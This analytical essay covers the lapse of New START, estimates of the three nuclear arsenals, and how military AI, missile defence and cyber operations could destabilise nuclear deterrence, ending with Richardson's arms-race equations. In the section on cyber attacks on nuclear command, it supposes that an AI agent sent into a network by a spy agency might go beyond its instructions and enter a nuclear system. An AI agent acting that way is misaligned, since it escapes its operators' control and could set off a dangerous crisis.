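| February 2023 | Russia suspended its participation in New START | Data exchanges and most notifications |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expired | The legal limits |

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences against small arsenals such as North Korea's. Russia was less concerned with that aim than with the possibility that the defences would grow and might one day stop much of a Russian retaliation. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have abolished land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the weapons that most increase the advantage of striking first.

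In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. One was Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia says the missile flew 14,000 km in October 2025. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) expect Russia to need several more years before it can deploy the missile.

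The United States and Russia blamed each other for the end of the INF Treaty. The United States, with NATO's support, said that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Trump also objected that China, which had never signed, was free to build as many of these missiles as it liked.

Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads, and it is building a base for it in Belarus. Lewis thinks putting the Oreshnik in Belarus broke New START as well. He says Putin treats it as an intercontinental or an intermediate-range missile, whichever suits him. Whether Lewis is right depends on the treaty's definitions, and the commission that could have discussed them was no longer meeting.

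Putin suspended New START in 2023, saying that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while NATO openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, an Associated Press report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Both explanations could be true. Ukraine had struck Russian bomber bases with drones in December 2022, so Moscow had reason to worry about inspections even if it also wanted to use them as leverage.

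### What the limits were worth without inspections

Without inspections, the limits on launchers were easier to verify than the limit on warheads, because analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images but not the warheads inside each missile.

The last figures Russia and the United States exchanged were for September 2022. Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. The State Department then said it could no longer verify Russia's total. In a 2025 report, it judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024.

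Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on its ballistic missiles in January 2026, a month before the limit expired. That would be 46 over the limit, even before counting any bombers. An estimate like this could easily be wrong by 3 per cent, so it is not evidence that Russia cheated. But the United States had to rely on intelligence alone to judge whether Russia was complying with a limit that inspectors used to check by counting warheads.

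The limits still had some value between 2023 and 2026. Neither side is known to have added hundreds of warheads, though the war in Ukraine and production problems may have restrained Russia as much as the treaty did. The treaty's expiry ended the legal limits, the agreed definitions, the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites when they were checking compliance, and any obligation to resume inspections.

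### The three arsenals

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 are:

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| Stored warheads | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Change in stockpile since January 2025 | 0 | +91 | +20 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | 0 |

The deployed figures exceed 1,550 partly because SIPRI counts the American bombs in Europe and all the warheads kept at bomber bases. Most of Russia's 91-warhead increase over the year came from a reassessment of its shorter-range weapons, not from new production.

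Each side can see a threat in the other's stored warheads. Between 1,830 and 1,850 of the American ones are strategic, compared with about 810 of the Russian ones, so the United States could put many more warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers than Russia could. Russia, however, has about 1,794 shorter-range warheads in storage, and the United States has 80 to 100, with slightly more in Europe. A government may keep such a reserve as insurance against technical failure, but its rival also has to plan for the reserve being used to break out of the limits.

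China's nuclear arsenal is growing from a low base. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, cites the Pentagon's projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. To reach that number by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 warheads a year, nearly four times as many as SIPRI estimates it added in 2025. This is possible, because China has built hundreds of new silos. Even then, its stockpile would be only about a quarter of the current size of the US or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

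### Three positions on a new treaty

The United States considers a treaty without China out of date. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that true arms control had to include China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". When Obama and Medvedev agreed to the New START limit of 1,550 warheads, American planners faced one large nuclear rival, and they now expect to face two. Trump has also called the treaty badly negotiated.

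Russia holds that some limits are better than none. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. He did not offer to restore inspections. The offer suited Russia, which was already at the limit and had fewer strategic warheads in reserve than the United States, but a state worried only about an arms race would have made it too. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, complains that Washington let the treaty lapse to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", meaning its larger reserve.

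China says that its nuclear forces are "not at all on the same scale" as those of the United States and Russia, and that it will not join disarmament talks at this stage. It urged the United States to accept Putin's offer. China's argument about scale is strong for warheads but weaker for launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although many may be empty.

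Russia wants any talks that include China to include Britain and France as well. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes that both countries, with about 225 and 290 warheads respectively, refuse for the same reason as China. Together with the American stockpile, their warheads total 4,215, which is close to Russia's 4,400. France announced in March 2026 that it would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

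A treaty between three rivals is also harder to design than one between two. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on matching the United States, then $U = R + C$ and $R = U$, where $U$, $R$ and $C$ are the three arsenals, so $C$ must be zero. Either China would have to give up its nuclear weapons, or the United States or Russia would have to accept less than it wanted. The United States has not officially made this demand, but Americans who think the country must be able to fight both rivals at once are close to it.

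### What has happened since February 2026

On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to resume high-level talks between their armed forces, which had stopped in 2021. They may also have agreed informally to keep to the old limits for six months while they discussed a new treaty. Lewis and Stein discuss a report by Axios that Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had reached such a deal in Abu Dhabi.

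Accounts of this deal conflict. Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ* (2026) also says the two countries agreed to six months of restraint. The Union of Concerned Scientists says Trump, who had called Putin's offer a good idea in October 2025, explicitly rejected it. Perhaps he turned down the public offer of a year while his envoys accepted a shorter private one. The six months ended in August without a treaty, and a source in the Russian Foreign Ministry told Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

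There is no public evidence that either side has exceeded the old limits by much since February, but an increase would probably be hard to detect. Lewis expects American submarines to return to sea with more warheads after port visits, and points out that the Russians would not know. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years. Russia would replace old missiles with new ones that carry more warheads, while the United States could add warheads to its existing missiles, refill empty launchers and build new shorter-range weapons. American supporters of these steps justify them by pointing to China's build-up, so Russia could face a larger American force because of China's actions.

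In a small example of a spiral, both countries have also moved closer to nuclear testing, at least in words. HeadTopics' *USA Russland China Atomwaffen G20 Gespräche New Start*, a German news summary, recalls that Trump announced nuclear tests in late 2025 because he did not want the United States to be the only country that refrained. He turned out not to mean nuclear explosions, but Putin responded by telling his government to study whether Russia should test.

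### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit between the three countries' leaders. In a short joint declaration, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other points were about reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

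The nuclear promise has no date. A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), notes that the leaders did not mention treaty negotiations or the wars in Ukraine and Iran. They also said nothing about numbers, inspections or data. Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect talks soon, according to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo* (2026) by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE. He added that any talks would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technology.

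Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the wording in Geneva in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later, so a statement like this can precede a substantive agreement. But the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, also endorsed it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) argues that the text should be thrown out, and notes that Reagan and Gorbachev at least named Afghanistan in their 1987 summit statement.

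Reasoning like Glaser's shows why the declaration should reassure the three governments only a little. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that another is expansionist. An expansionist government would sign a statement like this as readily as a peaceful one, since it gives up nothing by signing, so the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. But a government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to accept inspections. If 90 per cent of peaceful governments would accept them but only 30 per cent of expansionist ones, acceptance would lower the estimate to about 8 per cent.

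The promised dialogue could still be useful if it restored some of the lost information. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has proposed bringing back notifications of nuclear movements and exercises, which would not require China to accept a limit on its arsenal. Russia kept one channel open when it suspended New START, saying it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

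### Cause or symptom?

One objection to the argument that the loss of arms control feeds the rivalry is that rivals stop signing treaties because they are already rivals. SIPRI's yearbook chapter on arms control lends this some support, reporting that poor relations and a lack of dialogue continued to impede progress in 2025. The strategist Colin Gray made the general case in 1992, arguing that states can agree on arms control only when they get on well enough not to need it.

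The end of New START fits Gray's view fairly well. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, and Putin cited the war when he suspended the treaty. The big American and Russian modernisation programmes and China's build-up all began while the treaty was in force, so its expiry cannot have caused them. China was also never bound by any of these agreements. Kristensen and Korda name the lack of treaties as only one of several reasons states modernise, and think the most important is probably the wish to keep a secure second-strike capability as rivals improve their weapons and defences.

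The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when its relations with Russia were unusually good, for reasons that had little to do with Russia. Russia then abandoned START II and later said that it had built new weapons to get past American missile defences. China also cites those defences as a reason for its build-up. These explanations may be partly pretexts, since governments often look for respectable reasons to build weapons they want anyway, but the sequence is what a security dilemma would produce.

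Gray's rule also has exceptions. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam War, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour, where Soviet ships were docked. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. Joe Biden and Putin extended New START seven years after Russia had annexed Crimea. Hostile governments can agree on limits if both fear an unlimited race more than each other's cheating, and inspections do much to make that possible.

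It seems most likely that political hostility ended New START and that the treaty's absence now makes the hostility harder to manage. In 2019, an American planner who suspected that Russia was adding warheads could ask for an inspection. In 2026 the planner has to guess from satellites and intercepted messages, and will probably recommend preparing for the worst.

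## Whether military AI can be recognised as defensive

American planners have to guess how many warheads Russia has deployed, but they can count its silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. They cannot count its software that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

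Applying Jervis's theory to military AI requires knowing whether a rival can tell defensive uses from offensive ones, and whether AI makes attack or defence easier. A rival usually cannot tell the difference. Whether AI favours attack depends on how it is used, and much of the evidence is secret.

### Why software is hard to judge from outside

Suppose state A trains a program to pick out missile launchers in satellite images. A can use it to warn its officers that state B has sent its launchers into the forest, to check whether B is keeping to a treaty, or to give bomber crews their targets. The program is the same in all three cases. Only the people who receive its results differ, and B cannot see who they are.

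A can also change what the program does without moving anything B could photograph. Adding warheads to a submarine's missiles takes a port visit, but engineers can send a retrained model to many sites in a day. Even if A described its software honestly, B would learn little about what the software would do a month later.

A could try to reassure B by showing it the program, but this would make A less safe. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads without learning their design because the hosts kept them covered. It is much harder to show what a classifier is for without showing how to fool it. If B had a copy, it could test thousands of decoys and paint patterns on its own computers until it found one that made the program label a launcher as a lorry.

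B therefore learns almost nothing from a refusal to show the software, because a government planning a first strike would refuse and so would a frightened one. Warhead inspections are more informative because a peaceful government gives up little by accepting them.

B can still learn something from the hardware. Software cannot find a submarine without sensors in the water, and drones that patrol outside a rival's submarine base are more threatening than drones that guard a home port. However, armed forces are trying to connect every sensor to every weapon, which makes a sensor's position less revealing. According to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026), Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the US Army's space and missile defence command, wants an "any sensor, best shooter" approach across the United States.

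### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the White House on AI, described a similar problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A state that wants to protect its networks gains a lot by breaking into a rival's. It can learn which targets the rival's hackers have chosen and which tools they will use, and then block their attacks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had done this to Chinese military hackers.

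A state that finds an intruder in its networks cannot easily tell whether the intruder only wants warning of an attack. Preparing a network attack takes a long time, because the attackers have to get in, map the system and find what they can damage. A spy does most of the same things and can often add destructive code later. The victim may therefore think it has caught an attack at an early stage. It then has a reason to break into the intruder's networks to find out, which will alarm the intruder just as much.

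In December 2020, Americans discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. The US government blamed Russia, which denied it. Senator Richard Durbin called the operation virtually a declaration of war, while others saw ordinary espionage of a kind the United States also carries out. The hackers had reached the Energy Department, which looks after American nuclear warheads, though the department said the malware had stayed on its business networks.

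The United States responded with sanctions and expelled some diplomats. States have found spies in each other's sensitive networks for decades without going to war over it, so Buchanan's dilemma has been fairly mild in practice. It could be much worse if a state found an intruder in its NC3 networks during a crisis. The intruder might learn whether nuclear forces had received orders to prepare, which would be a valuable warning, but might also be able to block those orders. The victim would have little time to work out which the intruder intended.

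### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

AI would most clearly favour attack if it could find the weapons that a second strike depends on. Geist and Lohn (2018) gave an early warning of this in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, written for the American research organisation RAND after workshops with experts. They thought AI could weaken strategic stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because of how adversaries might perceive the technology.

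A state acts on what it believes about its rival's software. If Russia thought that American software could find its launchers, it would have reason to disperse them early or fire them first, even if the software did not work. For this reason, Lohn and Geist thought that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a nuclear weapon (*Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018).

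Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the arguments on both sides. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, while software combined their data with other intelligence in near real time. Seabed sensors could report submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A US Navy research project, Task Force Ocean, collected ocean data to train tracking software meant to outperform people.

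The main argument against this is that an attacker has to do more than find a launcher. It also has to send the position to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher drives away. If a launcher moves at speed $v$ and the weapon arrives a time $t$ after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

Suppose the launcher drives at 40 km an hour, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km. If analysts need an hour to find the launcher in their images and the missile needs 15 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be 50 km from where it was photographed. Covering every place it could have reached would take at least 156 warheads. If AI cut the hour to five minutes, the launcher could be only about 13 km away, and 11 or 12 warheads might be enough.

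In this invented example, AI cuts the resources needed for the attack by a factor of about 14, but the requirement is still very large because software cannot shorten the missile's flight. That could change if the launcher keeps to roads, which leaves it fewer places to go, or if a drone follows it until impact and guides the weapon to its new position. Continuous tracking is therefore much more threatening than faster analysis of occasional images.

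An attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time. If a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, about five will survive on average, and there is less than a 1 per cent chance that none will. Even at 99 per cent, the chance that none will survive is only 37 per cent. These figures hold only if each strike succeeds or fails independently, but a decoy that fooled the software once would probably fool it many times.

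Past searches for mobile missiles and submarines have had mixed results. During the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a later US Air Force survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Austin Long and Brendan Green, however, argued in 2015 that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War better than most scholars assumed. If they are right, a state's nuclear forces can be more vulnerable than the state or outside experts realise.

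Submarines are probably harder to find than launchers. If a sensor can detect a quiet submarine within 5 km, a patrol area of a million square kilometres would need about 12,700 sensors. Software that picked out fainter sounds and doubled the range would cut this to about 3,200, but the sensors would still need power and a way to get their data out of the water. Horowitz thinks too many sensors would be needed without better batteries and smaller electronics, even for British and Chinese submarines that have to pass through known narrow waters.

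Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if AI became far more intelligent than people. This is a strong claim about a technology that does not exist. The public evidence better supports the narrower view that tracking does not yet threaten the second strike of a large nuclear power. Horowitz accepts that this could change if batteries, communications and AI all improve faster than most experts expect.

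### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the American plan for a national missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, but the Pentagon has begun with something much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to stop an attack by a smaller state or a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons.

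The most controversial part is a network of interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch. Twelve companies entered a competition to design them. In August Guetlein told reporters that all of them looked likely to pass the first test, though he had not seen the results. On 30 November, Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* relayed a report that officials had cut five companies from parts of the competition because they had not done well enough. SpaceX was cut from the software part but can still compete to build the hardware. Flight tests should begin in 2027, and the Arms Control Association's *Space Force Seeks Space Interceptor Prototypes* (2025) gives June 2029 as the deadline for an interception.

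The programme's cost and funding are also uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a shield meeting Trump's order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein puts his own programme at $185 billion over ten. Trump asked for about $18 billion for 2027 in a separate spending bill, which the Republican leader in the Senate thought unlikely to pass. The regular budget request contains only about $400 million, according to Military Times. The Pentagon has nevertheless started to buy parts of the system, including 36 missile-tracking satellites for about $1.75 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Golden Dome for America* page.

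#### What AI would do in the shield

In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, Guetlein describes AI as part of Golden Dome's foundation. Software would combine data from military, commercial and sometimes allied sensors, choose the best weapon for each incoming missile and check whether the weapon had hit. Operators could set the level of automation "from none to fully automated". He expects them to rely more on automation as a battle speeds up.

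A mistaken interception would be much less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, so the case for automating missile defence is stronger than the case for automating NC3. But interceptors that can hit a missile in space could probably also hit satellites, including the ones that warn Russia and China of an attack. An automated system that hit a warning satellite by accident would appear to be blinding them before a first strike.

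#### How Russia and China see it

Russia and China condemned the plan in a joint statement in May 2026. Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* quotes their charge that the shield would destroy all types of missiles at every stage of flight "and before they are launched". The charge goes far beyond what Guetlein says the Pentagon is building, though Trump's order did ask for ways to defeat missiles before launch.

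There is good reason to doubt that the shield could ever do what they fear. Critics argue in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that no system could stop a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades, but no system has yet proved able to stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real attack. Guetlein himself told senators that using interceptors worth millions of dollars against much cheaper threats could not work for long, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. By Jervis's test of relative cost, retaliation still has the advantage.

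The fear is more reasonable given what a shield could do after an American first strike. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, so a first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 62. War on the Rocks gives the example of a limited Russian or Chinese attack with a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. A shield that could stop that attack might also stop most of what China had left, so Chinese planners have to worry about even a fairly modest shield. They may also bear in mind that any shield can be expanded.

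American planners could reply that the first stage makes a crisis safer, because a president protected from a surprise strike would feel less pressure to decide within minutes. Jervis's account gives this some support, since a defence that protects only the ability to retaliate threatens nobody. But interceptors that protect leaders in Washington also protect everyone else in the city, and the same satellites and software could later serve a much larger system.

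Eliason and Lynch argue in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that the attempt to build the shield, whether or not it succeeds, could at least for a time threaten the secure second strike that Russia and China want. This seems right, because both governments must choose now the weapons they will keep for decades, and they cannot wait until the 2030s to learn whether the shield works.

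### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

A cyber attack on NC3 could prevent retaliation without destroying any weapons, by blocking a warning or a launch order. Rendall and colleagues think that AI could improve cyber defence but could also threaten command and control. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had got into its systems.

AI can help either side because finding a software flaw is the same task whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Defenders have their own code and can test it before anyone else does, but they have to fix almost every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Armed forces also have to test changes to nuclear systems carefully, which probably slows their repairs.

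The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that commercial models are getting better at carrying out cyber attacks, which suggests that attackers will have better tools.

AI could make supply-chain attacks on nuclear networks easier. These attacks get in through software the victim trusts, as the SolarWinds hackers did, and can reach computers with no internet connection because somebody still has to install software on them. The Stuxnet worm got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant in roughly this way, probably on contractors' equipment, and damaged centrifuges there. An AI agent that a spy agency sent into another network might also go beyond its instructions and enter a nuclear one, and the victim would have no reason to believe that this was an accident.

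Such tests do not show that AI could break into a nuclear command system. Testers usually build the targets themselves, and very few people outside governments know what real nuclear networks look like. Some of these networks use old or purpose-built equipment, and real defenders would be watching for intruders. An attacker would also have to succeed at a chosen moment, against several backup channels. If a president had four independent ways to send an order, and an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all four would be about 6 per cent. That chance would be higher if the channels shared a supplier or software, since one flaw could then disable them together.

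A government planning a first strike would find it hard to rely on a cyberattack against its target's nuclear systems, because it could not fully test the attack in advance. But the target can never prove that its systems are free of intruders, so it may decide to launch earlier in a crisis or to let local commanders fire without a further order.

### Placing military AI in the four worlds

On the evidence so far, the main uses of AI belong roughly here in Jervis's four worlds, with "defence" meaning the ability to retaliate:

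| Use of AI | Which side has the advantage | Can a rival tell what it is for? | Nearest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile missiles | Defence, probably | Hardly | 2 |
| Finding submarines | Defence, by a wider margin | Partly, from where the sensors are | 2 or 4 |
| Missile warning | Defence, if it gives leaders more time | Partly, but the same data can guide interceptors | 2 or 4 |
| Missile defence | Defence, because missiles are cheaper than a shield | No | 2 |
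| Cyber operations against NC3 | Unknown, possibly attack | No | 1 or 2 |
| Decision support | Either | No | Unclear |
| Autonomous weapons | Depends on the weapon | Sometimes | Varies |

Most of these uses fall in or near the second world, where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Continuous tracking of launchers and reliable attacks on command networks are the main developments that could lead from there to the first and most dangerous world.

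Decision support is hard to classify as offensive or defensive because faster decisions can help an attacker or a defender. Horowitz notes that software which recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. But he adds that if AI speeds up conventional war, a state may fear losing before it can decide how to respond, and may adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance.

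Autonomous weapons vary just as much in how defensive they are. Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, in 2018, although it is still unclear how close it is to deployment. It could make Russia's retaliation more certain, which Jervis's terms would class as defensive. It could also have an accident with nobody on board to notice. An unarmed drone that followed Russian submarines would endanger no one directly but would be much more offensive.

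States' beliefs about military technology could also create more danger than the technology itself, as they did in 1914. Horowitz expects something similar in the early years of a new technology, when people tend to overrate it. An attacker might then trust its tracking software too much, while its rival fears the software too much. He thinks people will judge AI more accurately as they gain experience with it. That may be true of an officer who uses a program every day, but a rival who never sees the program cannot gain that experience.

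The same technology can also leave some states much more vulnerable than others. If better tracking allowed a first strike to destroy 97 per cent of a state's warheads, a state with 4,400 would have 132 left, and one with 50 would have one or two. Horowitz expects states that feel this vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate their nuclear forces.

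## How each side's AI programme prompts the other's

A government that automates its forces because it feels vulnerable can make its rival feel vulnerable too. Zatsepina calls such dynamics "recursive", because each side's move gives the other a reason for its next one. AI researchers use the same word for AI systems that help build better AI systems. Either kind of recursion can happen without the other, since two armies could provoke each other with quite ordinary software, and a single company could use AI to build better AI without having a rival. People worry most about the two combined. If governments believe that whoever automates AI research first will pull too far ahead to catch, each has a strong reason to hurry in case the other does it first.

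### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, described the first kind of recursion with a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write them as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' levels of arms, and $dx/dt$ is how fast the first country's level is changing. The number $k$ is how strongly that country reacts to its rival's arms, and $a$ is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The number $g$ covers whatever would make it arm even against an unarmed rival, such as ambition or a grievance. The rival's corresponding numbers are $l$, $b$ and $h$.

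Suppose the two countries are alike, with $a = 1$ and $g = 10$. Their arms stop growing when the burden of cost balances reaction and grievance together, which happens at

$$x = y = \frac{g}{a-k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, each side settles at 20. If $k$ is 0.9, each settles at 100, and at 0.95 the level doubles to 200. At 1 they never settle, and above 1 their arms grow faster and faster.

In this model, doubling ambition, $g$, doubles the level at which arms settle. As long as $k$ stays below $a$, the race will settle however large $g$ is. A security dilemma acts through $k$, because a frightened state arms in response to its neighbour's arming.

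If the countries differ, their arms levels settle when $ab$ is greater than $kl$, so a calm country can keep the race stable even when the other is nervous. If the first reacts at 1.5 and the second at only 0.5, with both costs at 1 and both grievances at 10, the first settles at 100 and the second at 60. If the calm country's reaction rose to 0.7, $kl$ would be 1.05 and neither country's arms would settle.

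The outcome can also depend on how many arms each side starts with. Suppose both countries react strongly, with $k = 1.5$, but have some goodwill towards each other, so that $g$ is −10. If each begins with 15 units of arms, both disarm. If each begins with 25, both race, although their feelings are the same. In such a case, a treaty that only reduced the number of arms could turn a race into disarmament.

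Faria and Martynyuk add a delay between one side's action and the other's response, and find that a long enough delay can turn a stable balance into growing swings, even when $ab$ is greater than $kl$. For two identical countries with $a = 1$ per year, their formula puts the longest stable delay at $\pi/(2(1+k))$ years, which is about a year if $k$ is 0.5 and about ten months if it is 0.9. They conclude that slow decisions can make an arms race worse. However, their model assumes that a country responds to the cost of its own arms as slowly as it responds to its rival's arms. The result depends on this assumption, because if a country responded to its own costs at once, no delay in reacting to the rival would upset the balance.

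#### What would raise the reaction

Several of the conditions Zatsepina describes would raise $k$, and the loss of inspections is the easiest to put in numbers. Suppose a planner wants 80 warheads for every 100 the rival deploys, so $k$ is 0.8. The rival has 1,550, but without inspections the planner has to allow for as many as 2,200 and so asks for 1,760. That is 1.14 times the rival's real number, which puts $k$ above 1 although the planner is no more nervous than before.

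Differences in doctrine would also raise $k$, as would software that looks the same whether meant for attack or defence, because both lead a government to respond more strongly to what its rival builds.

AI could also lower $a$, the burden of cost. Companies fund most AI development in the hope of profit, so armed forces can adopt the results for much less than they cost to create. If $a$ fell from 1 to 0.9 while $k$ stayed at 0.9, the race would no longer have a limit.

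#### Does the model fit history?

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. When he plotted each year's increase in their combined spending against the total, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, as the model predicts. But there were only four points, and any total that grows by a steady percentage also gives a straight line, even if the countries aren't reacting to each other. Later researchers have tested the model on other rivalries, including the Cold War, with conflicting results.

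The equations are therefore poor for forecasting, but more useful for separating what a country does because of its rival from what it would have done anyway.

### Reactions in the record

American officials have often named China as a reason for military AI. The Pentagon's 2019 summary of its first AI strategy cited Chinese and Russian investment as grounds for moving faster. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, pointing to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator is better evidence than the strategy that the United States was reacting to China, because the Pentagon designed it to counter a particular Chinese advantage.

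In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a capable person. The White House named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump played down calls to slow AI development, and Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

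His administration has not always acted as if it believed this. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chip exports to China and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 there under certain conditions. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the century would probably not do this.

China's State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017, nine months after the White House published an AI research plan. The Chinese plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal for China to lead the world in it by 2030. The Chinese armed forces have since adopted the goal of "intelligentised" warfare. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the American plan, but China also had many economic reasons to want a strong AI industry.

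There is much less evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, which means AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as though it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some Chinese companies do have this ambition. The head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's main objective, though that is not evidence of a state programme.

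Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may come to feel it has to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. This would be an unusual security dilemma, in which talk about a rival's programme helps create it.

Export controls on chips have already had a similar effect. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow China's military modernisation. China responded by increasing support for its own chipmakers. American officials saw the restriction as a precaution, but it also hurt Chinese companies with no military ties, and Chinese leaders could reasonably see it as an attempt to hold their country back.

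#### Catch up and overtake

Russia's leaders speak most openly about reacting to their rivals' AI programmes. In 2017 Putin said whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said in 2021 that AI had to be built into the weapons that would define the future armed forces. That year, experts at a Defence Ministry centre that studies foreign militaries called for AI to support decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. In December 2022 Putin told his defence chiefs to bring AI into every level of military decision-making, and in February 2024 he approved a new national AI strategy to 2030, 40 pages longer than the 2019 version.

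Zatsepina writes that Soviet leaders used the slogan "catch up and overtake" to justify industrial and military growth, a larger nuclear arsenal and territorial expansion. She also cites Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, who finds that Russia already fears falling behind the United States and China.

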